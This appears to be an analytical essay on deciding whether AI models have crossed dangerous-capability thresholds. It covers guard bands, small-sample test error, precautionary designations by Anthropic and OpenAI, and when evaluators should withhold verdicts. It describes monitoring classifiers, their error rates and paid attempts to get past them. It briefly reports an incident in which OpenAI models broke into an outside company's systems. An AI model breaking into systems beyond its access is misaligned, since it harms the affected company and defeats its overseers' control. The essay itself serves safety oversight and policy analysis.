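Engineers face the same problem when they check a product against a limit. Suppose a shaft must be no more than 20 mm wide, and the gauge has a standard error of 0.01 mm. A shaft that measures 19.995 mm appears to be within the limit but has a 31% chance of being too wide. To reduce this risk, the factory can accept only shafts that measure less than 19.98 mm, which leaves a gap of 0.02 mm called a guard band. A shaft that measures 19.98 mm has only about a 2% chance of being too wide.

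JCGM 106, a 2012 international guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, describes this method. It calls the real requirement (20 mm) the tolerance limit and the reading that the inspector uses (19.98 mm) the acceptance limit. It calls the chance of accepting a bad part the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. A guard band lowers the consumer's risk and raises the producer's.

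The band can also go on the other side of the limit. In one of the guide's examples, a police radar has a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only for readings above about 107 km/h. A wrongful fine is considered worse than a missed one, so the driver gets the benefit of the doubt, as the customer does in the shaft example.

For an AI capability threshold, the public is in the customer's position. The band therefore belongs below the line, and the developer would announce "not reached" only if its estimate was below the line by a margin set in advance. The cost rule determines the margin's width. With a line at 2 and the precision of METR's estimate, the limits are as follows.

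| How much worse a missed crossing is | Act when p is above | Say "not reached" only if the estimate is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 2.00 |
| 3 times | 25% | 1.80 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.63 |
| 19 times | 5% | 1.54 |
| 99 times | 1% | 1.38 |

The measured 1.9 is outside the guard band only if the two mistakes are about equally bad. If wrongly declaring "not reached" is 99 times as bad as wrongly declaring "reached", even METR's alternative figure of 1.4 would be too high to call "not reached", assuming it is as precise as the 1.9.

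A guard band covers only errors in measuring what the model or company can do today. Developers need a separate safety buffer for growth in ability before the next test. A developer that uses one margin for both will probably leave too little room for each.

### Guard bands for test scores

The same method works for the invented biology quiz with 100 questions and a cut-off of 80. For a model whose true score is 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the developer wants no more than a 10% risk of missing such a model, it needs a band of 1.28 standard errors, or about 5 points, below the cut-off. It would then rule the ability out only if the model scored below about 75. With 400 questions, that limit would rise to about 77, so the developer can narrow the band by using a bigger test.

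These figures are valid only if every question is a separate piece of evidence. Many tests include several questions about one experiment or document, and a model that misunderstands it gets them all wrong. If the questions come in groups of five and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of √3, to about 7 points. The limit then falls to 71. A developer that ignores the grouping will announce "not reached" for scores that don't support that conclusion.

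Hard tests often have few tasks, which makes the error bars very wide. A model that solves 7 tasks out of 14 has a 95% interval from 23% to 77%. If a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker with a dozen chances would probably succeed at least once. To show that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence level, the testers would need 59 attempts without a success.

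Even a very high upper limit should be taken seriously. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's view that the upper limit on the model's time horizon, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from limited test data. This is a reason to doubt that the horizon really was 20 hours, but the data still couldn't exclude it. Joel Becker of METR was right not to dismiss the even wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6. "We don't want to hide behind that. I think that's real uncertainty," he said in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

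#### Error that statistics can't see

A guard band calculated from the number of questions does not account for weak elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. A guard band would have had to be 66 percentage points wide to cover the increase from 5% to 71%, and no developer would adopt such a wide band in advance.

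Like OpenAI, Barnett and Thiergart treat test results only as lower bounds on a model's capability. If they are entirely right, a guard band for sampling error is falsely reassuring, because that error is small compared with how much the test may understate the model's capability. But the example involves an early model and a basic set-up, and scores should have less room to rise when testers start with the best tools available. Developers can also measure how much scores rise with further work. If outside teams have typically raised a lab's scores on a certain kind of test by 5 to 15 points, the lab should lower the cut-off by roughly 15 points before it considers sampling error.

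The lab would subtract because weak elicitation lowers scores. Scores can also be inflated, for instance when the answers were in the training data, and testers need to check for this separately.

### Should the number be fixed at all?

Outsiders can check claims against a published number. METR could object to the phrase "less than a factor of 2" because Anthropic's policy gave the figure 2, which METR could compare with 1.97. If the policy had referred only to "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic and METR could have disagreed indefinitely about what counted as dramatic.

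A cut-off chosen in advance also protects a company from wishful thinking. By the time the results arrive, the company has spent a great deal on the model, the release date is near and competitors are making progress. Even sincere people then find reasons why a high score doesn't count. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 had no cut-off, which left room for this kind of reasoning.

A fixed cut-off constrains a developer less if the developer can easily change it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and concludes that "the central principle is trust". Version 3.0 of the policy dropped several earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, argues that specific commitments were the wrong strategy and that ambitious goals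 are better. Mowshowitz replies that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between labs and governments harder.

Both have a point, but the dispute is mostly about promises to stop, which are far more burdensome to keep than a promise to announce a result. Karnofsky's argument is much weaker against a commitment to declare a threshold reached when an estimate passes a certain number. A developer could also make its cut-offs harder to evade by applying any revision only to models whose training starts after it publishes the change.

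#### Arbitrary lines

There is no important practical difference between an acceleration of 1.97 and one of 2.03. With METR's precision, the chance that the true value is above the cut-off of 2 rises only from 46% to 54% between those two estimates. A policy that triggers its full response at 2.03 but none at 1.97 therefore bases the whole decision on a trivial difference.

A fixed cut-off is harder to defend for AI capabilities than for driving speeds. Both are arbitrary, but speed limits work well enough, and the usual defence is that a clear line in roughly the right place is better than a separate argument about every driver. Police deal with millions of drivers, so small injustices average out, but a lab may make only a handful of threshold determinations in a year, and each one near the line matters a good deal.

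#### Lines that go out of date

A cut-off stops being useful once models pass it easily, as Opus 4.6 did with a 34-fold training speed-up against a cut-off of fourfold. Anthropic's twofold cut-off should last longer because it refers to a rate of progress, and the company can change the underlying benchmarks without changing the cut-off. However, the result then depends on how the company combines those benchmarks. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on such choices.

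#### Tuning the result

That range also lets a company choose the analysis whose result it prefers. Suppose the true acceleration is 2.2, and a company runs five analyses, each as precise as METR's and with independent errors. Each has a 27% chance of giving a figure below 2, and the chance that at least one does is 80%. Real analyses of the same data share many of their errors, so the true chance would be lower, but a company that wanted to report "not reached" could often find an analysis to support it.

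Choosing the analysis in advance would do more to prevent this than dropping the fixed cut-off, which would only give the developer more choices. Before the results are known, the developer could publish which models it will include, how it will handle missing scores and how large a guard band it will use. It could also commit to reporting every analysis it runs, so that readers see the 1.4 alongside the 1.9.

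A good compromise is for the developer to fix how probable it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before it acts, and how it will estimate that probability, but let the tests change as models improve. Outsiders would find this harder to check than a simple score, because they would have to examine the assumptions behind the estimate. They could at least repeat the arithmetic, which they can't do when a committee makes a holistic judgement.

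### Several small steps instead of one switch

Much of the difficulty near a cut-off comes from tying every safeguard to the same cut-off. The cost rule doesn't require this, because safeguards differ in what they cost and how much harm they prevent. A developer can work out a separate probability at which to apply each one. The following example, for the AI research threshold, is invented.

| Measure | How much worse it is to omit it wrongly than to take it needlessly | Take it when p is above |
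|---|---|---|
| Ask an outside team to repeat the analysis | 99 times | 1% |
| Log and review all AI research work | 19 times | 5% |
| Tighten security against theft of the models | 4 times | 20% |
| Delay the next large training run | Equally bad | 50% |

With p at 37%, the company would take the first three measures, and at 56% it would also delay the training run. The sceptic who put p at 9% would still want the outside analysis and the logging. People in this dispute would therefore disagree about the delay and the security, but they would all start the analysis and logging, which are cheaper, at once.

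Anthropic already varies its commitments by type of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promises filters and security to address the risk of biological weapons, while for sabotage it promises to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. But within each danger, the commitment depends on a single yes-or-no judgment. A schedule like the one above would make it also depend on the strength of the evidence.

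A graded schedule has more cut-offs for an estimate to fall close to, but less depends on each one. A company therefore gains less by pushing an estimate from 21% to 19% than it would if that let it avoid every safeguard at once. A more serious worry is that the company could take the less demanding steps every time and always find that p was slightly too low for the most demanding one. To guard against this, it would have to publish the schedule before the assessment and report its estimate of p with the result.

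Some measures also can't be taken partially. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and the developer can't get them back. Security is similar, since a half-finished defence may not slow a capable thief at all. For steps like these, F and M have to include the value of waiting. Holding the weights back for three months to run a better test means losing three months of benefits, but a mistaken release can't be undone. The developer should therefore hold them back at a much lower p than it would need for a reversible decision.

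## What should a lab do when it cannot rule a threshold out?

Labs have usually responded with a precautionary designation, applying a threshold's safeguards without claiming that the model has reached it. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it for ChatGPT agent that July and for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The evidence differed considerably across these cases. In other cases, labs made no designation despite doubts that look just as serious.

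### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. The threshold at issue, then called CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had concluded that it couldn't rule this out. Most of the answer is in the system card, which gives the biology results for Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic tested alongside it.

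| Test | Anthropic's safe range | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a bioweapon | 2.8 times or less | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First virology task, five attempts | Below 50% | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task, five attempts | Below 50% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Below the expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapon knowledge, 33 questions | Fewer than 27 at expert level | 17 | 17 |

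For the first test, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. This 2.53-fold uplift was inside the safe range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the ability.

That was sensible for such a small trial. Anthropic reports both averages with a range of plus or minus 13 points. If this is the spread between participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If the 13 points mean something else, the interval is wider. Anthropic had in effect applied a guard band, although it hadn't published one.

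Sonnet 4 was outside the safe range on three of the five tests, yet Anthropic cleared it. The company had good reasons to discount the image questions, because even an older model had beaten the experts on them. The other two tests were virology tasks. For these, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule the ability out, a score above 80% would rule it in, and a score in between would require more testing. Sonnet 4 scored in between on both. Anthropic noted that the scores were below 80% and relied on the uplift trial and on outside experts, who found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the participants in the trial had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. So Anthropic did not apply the burden of proof uniformly, even in the case that made that burden well known.

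The test results were only one reason for the designation. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous model to put the next one under the stronger protections whether or not it had shown they were necessary, partly to get practice in running them. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

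The new protections included classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers and introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so stealing something as large as a model would take a long time. Anthropic promised to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding.

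### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, showed no jump in any biology score. It did no better than earlier models on a virology test and was still worse than the median expert at finding faults in laboratory protocols. But on ten questions that required searching scattered literature, it got 4 right, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold.

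This reasoning corrects a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before. If every model is slightly better than the last, no single comparison will look alarming. But OpenAI could have defended the opposite verdict, because seven outside experts found that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and that the agent made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

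OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Two monitoring models checked all of the agent's traffic, and OpenAI banned users who tried to get around them.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used a more explicit rule. It had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It assigned one benchmark to each skill. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes excelling on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that fails any one of them can be cleared. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, which meant that it might be High.

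Requiring every test to agree before declaring a model High can miss many real crossings, so the rule is safe only if every truly High model would pass every test. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High because it lacked consistency. On the consistency benchmark, that model scored 87% and the newer one 90%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts. The gap was larger on the simulated networks, where the older model solved 8 of 15 scenarios and the newer one solved 12.

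There was also evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was below the threshold. The security company Irregular gave it a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none. OpenAI still treated the model as High. The company required users who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity, and it sent some risky requests to a weaker model.

Readers could easily miss that both designations were precautionary. Fortune (2025) reported that the label on ChatGPT agent "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, but OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence of this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to the confusion by calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

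### What changed for Astra between 7 August and 1 September

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it had a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model, including in training. It also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary.

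By 1 September OpenAI had a different kind of evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reported that Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

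A working attack on protected software is much closer to the ability named in the threshold than a benchmark score is, because a score needs a cut-off and an argument about what it means. That is why OpenAI could move from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in less than four weeks.

The published evidence still doesn't fully match the threshold's wording, which requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems "without human intervention". The threshold can also be met by novel attack strategies carried out from start to finish. OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system, and its summary of the threshold requires only that no person be "guiding each step", which is a looser condition. On a strict reading, OpenAI could therefore have kept the designation precautionary. But waiting for attacks on many more systems would be a strange use of caution, and OpenAI may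 have had results that it did not publish.

OpenAI's August precaution put tighter security in place more than three weeks before the company had the firmer evidence. Some of its other pauses in that period were a response to the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models broke into an outside company's systems. Those pauses aren't evidence of how OpenAI treats a threshold it can't rule out.

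### Doubt at the next level up

Anthropic has been slower to apply precaution to its second biology threshold. In 2025 it called this threshold CBRN-4, described it as substantial uplift for moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and judged Opus 4 to be far below it. By February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the CBRN-4 rule-out was "less clear" than it would like, in a passage quoted by Transformer. It added that a clear rule-out might soon be "difficult or impossible under the current regime". It released the model under the existing ASL-3 protections, as it did on the AI research threshold.

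Anthropic released Opus 4.6 nineteen days before it announced a new policy, so it still had to meet the older burden of proof, which required finding the model sufficiently far below the threshold. A less clear rule-out is still a rule-out, but Anthropic's own description of the evidence makes it hard to accept that the company met that burden. Zvi argued more generally that if a model passes all of a developer's tests for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has it or admit that the tests weren't good enough.

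The new policy replaced the old thresholds with CB-1, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

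These two statements are compatible. When Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, it explained that CB-2 is about "functionally replacing rare expert talent", the scarce resource in developing novel weapons. Suppose one state laboratory already employs the necessary specialists and another does not. A model that saved the first laboratory a year of work would provide significant uplift, but it would not have crossed CB-2 if the second laboratory still failed because nobody there knew what to try.

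Anthropic also took some precautions without declaring a threshold crossed. It made the filters on Claude Fable 5, which it released with Mythos 5, stricter than it considered ideal. The security company SOCRadar reports that Anthropic extended the biology filters beyond a narrow set of weapons questions because it was concerned about well-resourced actors. When a filter is triggered, an older model answers instead.

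#### Was the standard of proof the same?

Anthropic doesn't appear to have been consistent when it could not rule a threshold out. For the novice threshold in 2025, being unable to rule the ability out was enough to trigger the next level of protection. For CB-2, Anthropic admitted to considerable doubt and went with its best judgement. A policy change explains part of the difference. *Section 2*, hugobowne's reader's notes on an earlier Mythos model, says the new policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. That can't explain Opus 4.6, which came before the change.

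A lower standard at the higher level might be justified. There are far more novices than well-funded weapons teams, so a missed crossing at the novice level could help many more people. But a novel weapon could do much more harm than a known one, and a capable team is more likely to succeed in building it. I don't think this clearly justifies less caution about CB-2, and a cost-ratio rule could easily call for more caution.

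The simplest remedy would have been for Anthropic to give a probability that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2. "Much less clear" could mean a 3% chance, at which most people would accept "not crossed", or a 40% chance, at which many would want a precautionary designation.

Later verdicts also depend on this one. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not reached CB-2 either, and it based its choice of protections on the finding that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5. Even if the comparison is accurate, any doubt about Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5.

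### The argument for having to rule it out

Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safely below a threshold. The argument for this has four premises.

1. A missed crossing could do far more harm than a false alarm.
2. Tests tend to understate what a model can do, because testers rarely bring out its full ability.
3. The developer decides how hard to look. If only proof of danger obliges it to act, it can avoid acting by testing less.
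4. A developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later, but it can't take back help that an attacker has already received.

If all four are true, a developer should treat a threshold as reached until it has good evidence that it has not been.

The first premise is very plausible for biological weapons but less clear for cybersecurity. Defenders find and fix flaws using the same skills that attackers use, so a false alarm that blocks defenders' work also leaves people exposed to attack.

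The second is only partly true. Weak elicitation lowers scores, but test answers in the training data raise them. Written tests can also greatly overstate what a beginner will achieve in a laboratory, as the mid-2025 trial with novices suggested. A developer that knows which way its tests err should use that knowledge instead of assuming every score is too low.

I find the third premise the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on guessing how likely a disaster is. A lab has a reason to pay for good tests if it must rule out an ability before dropping expensive safeguards, but a reason not to if it can wait for proof of danger.

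This leaves open how good the evidence must be. Nobody can reduce the probability of a crossing to zero, so "cannot rule out" has to mean that the probability is above some stated level. A lab can set that level by comparing the harm of missing a crossing with the harm of declaring one wrongly.

### Objections and replies

#### Saturated tests rule out nothing

Suppose a lab acts whenever it puts the chance of a crossing above 10%, and its estimate for a new model before testing is 15%. If every recent model passes the lab's quiz, another pass leaves the estimate at about 15%, and the lab has to act. The next model will be stronger, so the lab will start from a higher estimate. The lab is then basing every decision on its prior opinion, because the tests don't change its estimate.

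That is true, but the lab is still right to act at 15%, since an uninformative test is no reason to relax. It should say openly that it based the decision on its prior opinion, and look for a test that models can still fail. Such tests often exist. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of OpenAI's benchmarks but failed every one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. But such tests may not always be ready in time. Chris Painter of METR warned that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in", as Transformer reported.

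The objection is stronger when the prescribed response is to stop development, as it is for OpenAI's Critical models. If OpenAI had no usable tests and had to halt every model it couldn't clear, it might never be able to resume. A partial response avoids this problem. In August, for example, OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

#### False alarms hurt legitimate users

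The figures for ChatGPT agent give some idea of the drawbacks. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second of its two monitors had a precision of 0.647, so it should have let through about 35 of every 100 items it flagged. It also missed about 16% of the items it should have caught. OpenAI accepted the extra false alarms to catch more dangerous requests.

In ordinary use, the proportion of blocked conversations that are harmless could be much higher, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million biology conversations are dangerous, and a monitor catches 84 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. (These figures are invented.) For every million conversations, it would block almost 10,000 harmless ones, which is more than 99% of everything it blocks.

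Astra's safeguards can also interrupt work that has nothing to do with security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a flagged task in ChatGPT may wait for the user to review it, but a flagged task sent through OpenAI's API stops. That could be expensive for a company that runs long automated jobs.

Labs answer that they can give vetted users fuller access, and all the designations described here came with some version of this. Vetted access helps established research laboratories most. Anthropic's exemptions for Opus 4 went to organisations it already had a relationship with, which is little use to a student or an independent researcher. This is a good argument for narrower filters and faster vetting, but a weaker one against precaution itself, because safeguards such as better protection against theft hardly affect users.

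#### A label on every model tells nobody anything

OpenAI repeated its biology designation for GPT-5 in August 2025, with almost the same sentence about lacking definitive evidence. In February 2026 it was still "treating" GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology. Someone who reads "High" on every new model can't tell whether the danger has grown or the company has carried the label forward.

Some readers were unsure from the start what the label meant. A commenter on the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Praise can also make the difference less clear. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, commended OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk".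 If labs get credit for the label itself, they have less reason to find out whether it is accurate.

If the label is uninformative, the lab has a reason to keep updating the claim behind its safeguards, but not to remove them, because they work equally well either way. Anthropic's wording on novices changed. In May 2025 the company could not rule the ability out, in June 2026 it was treating Mythos 5 as having it, and by September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had it. OpenAI's firm designation of Astra was informative because the company had kept "cannot rule out" separate from "meets" in August.

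### What the designation should state

A precautionary designation is more useful if the developer says what evidence is missing, what result would lift the designation, and when it expects to have that result.

OpenAI supplied much of the first item for GPT-5.3-Codex. It explained that its simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack and fewer distractions than a real network. It could have turned those shortcomings into a condition for lifting the designation. For instance, it could have promised to build a network with active defenders by June, let an outside team equip the model as well as the team could, and run 59 independent attempts, enough to show a success rate below 5% if they all failed. It would still have had to argue that the network was a fair imitation of a real target and that better elicitation would not change the result.

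The developer should also state what result would lead it to replace the precautionary label with a finding of "reached". Otherwise it can keep a model under that label indefinitely, however strong the evidence becomes. For a cyber threshold, the result could be a working attack of the kind Astra produced. For a novice biology threshold, it could be a clear benefit in a laboratory trial, of a size fixed beforehand.

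If the date passes without a result, the safeguards should stay in place, and the developer should publish the reason for the delay and a new date. If safeguards expired automatically, a developer would benefit from testing slowly. The designation should also apply to new models unless they pass the same test, and the developer should say which model the original evidence came from so that readers can see how old the evidence is.

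## When should an evaluator withhold a judgement?

When its evidence is poor, an outside evaluator can only decide how much to publish. It can't apply safeguards as a precaution, as a lab can when it is unable to rule out that its model has crossed a threshold.

An evaluator may give no verdict, which leaves readers to judge the evidence alone. It may give a verdict without a single number, as METR did when it put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", and readers can often still act on that. Or it may publish a verdict and a number but not the evidence behind them, in which case readers have to trust the evaluator.

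METR's November report on Anthropic shows how much readers may have to take on trust. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration, and Mowshowitz reports that it also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to Infobae, METR's understanding of those bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and METR was not confident in its conclusion that none was significant. Without the redacted material, readers cannot judge that conclusion for themselves.

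Evaluators sometimes say that redactions did not affect their conclusions. This is useful to know, but the redacted material may still have been important. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a member of its staff, listed what METR had removed, including details of an "assurance checklist", and wrote that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. Yet METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers to the checklist with raising METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. METR had read those answers, so it would have reached the same conclusion with or without the redactions, but the public had not read them.

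### Chow's rule

Statisticians have a standard answer to the question of when to decline to answer. Chow's rule, from 1970, applies to a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories and is allowed to abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the classifier has confidence q in its best answer, answering has an expected cost of 1 − q. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − q is greater than c, so the classifier should abstain when

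q < 1 − c

When the two sides are equal, both choices carry the same penalty, and the classifier abstains under the formal statement in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 37% chance that a model has reached a threshold, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Its best answer is "not reached", which has an expected penalty of 0.37. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the evaluator should abstain, and it should answer only when the probability is below 20% or above 80%. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.4, it should answer "not reached". If that penalty is above 0.5, it should never abstain, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

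The rule also explains why a verdict doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 80%. Whether it is above 88% or 96% doesn't change the decision.

For AI thresholds, missing a crossing is worse than raising a false alarm. If a missed crossing has a loss of 9, a false alarm 1 and abstaining 0.5, the evaluator should say "not reached" only when 9p is below 0.5, where p is the probability that the threshold has been crossed. That means p must be under about 6%. The evaluator should say "reached" only when p is above 50%, and abstain in between.

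Applying the rule requires knowing these costs, which *MOBA* (2019) notes are often difficult to estimate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. This is especially a problem for an evaluator whose tests are saturated, because it needs a good estimate of the probability to decide whether its estimate is good enough to publish.

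### What happens after an abstention

A bigger problem is that Chow's rule treats the loss from abstaining as fixed. That is reasonable for a machine that sorts post, since it can pass an illegible envelope to a clerk. When an evaluator abstains about an AI model, the lab still has to release the model or hold it back, and the loss depends on which it does.

In the earlier invented example, unnecessary safeguards cost $50 million and a missed crossing does $450 million of expected harm. Suppose the last verdict was "not reached", and the lab holds the model back while it waits for a better test, which would catch 90% of crossings and wrongly flag 10% of models below the threshold.

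| What the lab does after an abstention | Expected cost if p is 5% | Expected cost if p is 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the last verdict | $22.5 million | $166.5 million |
| Treats the threshold as reached | $47.5 million | $31.5 million |
| Delays until the better test is ready | $7 million plus the cost of waiting | $19.8 million plus the cost of waiting |

Keeping the last verdict has the same consequences as announcing "not reached" again. The last verdict was usually about a weaker model, but keeping it is attractive because nobody has to justify a change. Anthropic did something close to this in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its overall risk rating for automated research at "low", although it was less confident in that rating and its best task-based tests had saturated. The rating may well have been right, but if a lab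 keeps its rating every time its tests become less informative, the rating will no longer reflect changes in its models.

Once p is above 10%, treating the threshold as reached has the lower expected loss of the two immediate responses. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an assessment by more than 100 experts, noted in an October update that several major developers had already done this for weapons-related risks.

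Delay gives the lab the best information, but at 37% it is better than immediate safeguards only if waiting costs less than about $12 million. Holding back a major model for even a few weeks would probably cost a large lab more than that. Unless the step is irreversible, the lab can usually apply the safeguards first and run the better test afterwards.

The evaluator can't impose any of these responses, but it can say which one it thinks its abstention supports. "We give no verdict, and we don't think the previous one still holds" is much harder for a lab to use as an excuse than "we give no verdict" alone.

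#### Silence as clearance

Without such a sentence, people may assume that a model passed. They have read too much into an evaluator's involvement before. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had to explain that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement and that nobody should consider the models "audited".

An abstention can be evidence that a model has reached a threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in five has reached it. The evaluator abstains on 40% of those models but only 10% of the others, because stronger models are harder to measure. Out of 100 models, it will abstain on 8 that have reached the threshold and 8 that have not. Someone who knows only that the evaluator abstained should therefore raise the probability that the model has reached the threshold from 20% to 50%, though many people would lower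 it.

### What evaluators publish instead of a verdict

A complete silence is rarely necessary, because evaluators can report the part of the answer they do know.

A lower bound can support a finding that a model has reached a threshold, but not a finding that it hasn't. METR's result for Mythos Preview would be good evidence that the model was above an 8-hour cut-off, since even the bottom of the interval was 8.5 hours, but it wouldn't establish whether the model was above or below a 40-hour cut-off.

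If an evaluator reports several estimates and states the assumptions behind each, readers can check whether those assumptions affect their decision. For example, METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed in how they treated cheating, all exceed 10 hours, but only two exceed 40. Someone with a 40-hour cut-off therefore needs to first decide how to count cheating.

A reader can be fairly confident from METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic that progress had sped up, but not tenfold. A lab whose cut-off lies outside the range can act without knowing where in the range the true value is.

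#### "Too early to tell"

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, withheld judgement on how fast models' cyberattack skills were improving. In February it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives no new doubling time because it was "too early to tell" whether the jump marked a new pace.

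AISI had good reason to withhold a judgement. Its suite had only six tasks of 8 hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Six successes out of six alone show only that the true success rate on such tasks is above about 61% (at 95% confidence). AISI would have needed 14 out of 14 to show that the rate was above 80%.

AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without that cap, success rates were so high that time horizons became "impossible to calculate". The cap makes models comparable over time, but AISI's figures understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do. In its simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that more would probably still help. The capped figures can therefore show how fast models are improving, but not that a model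 is below a threshold.

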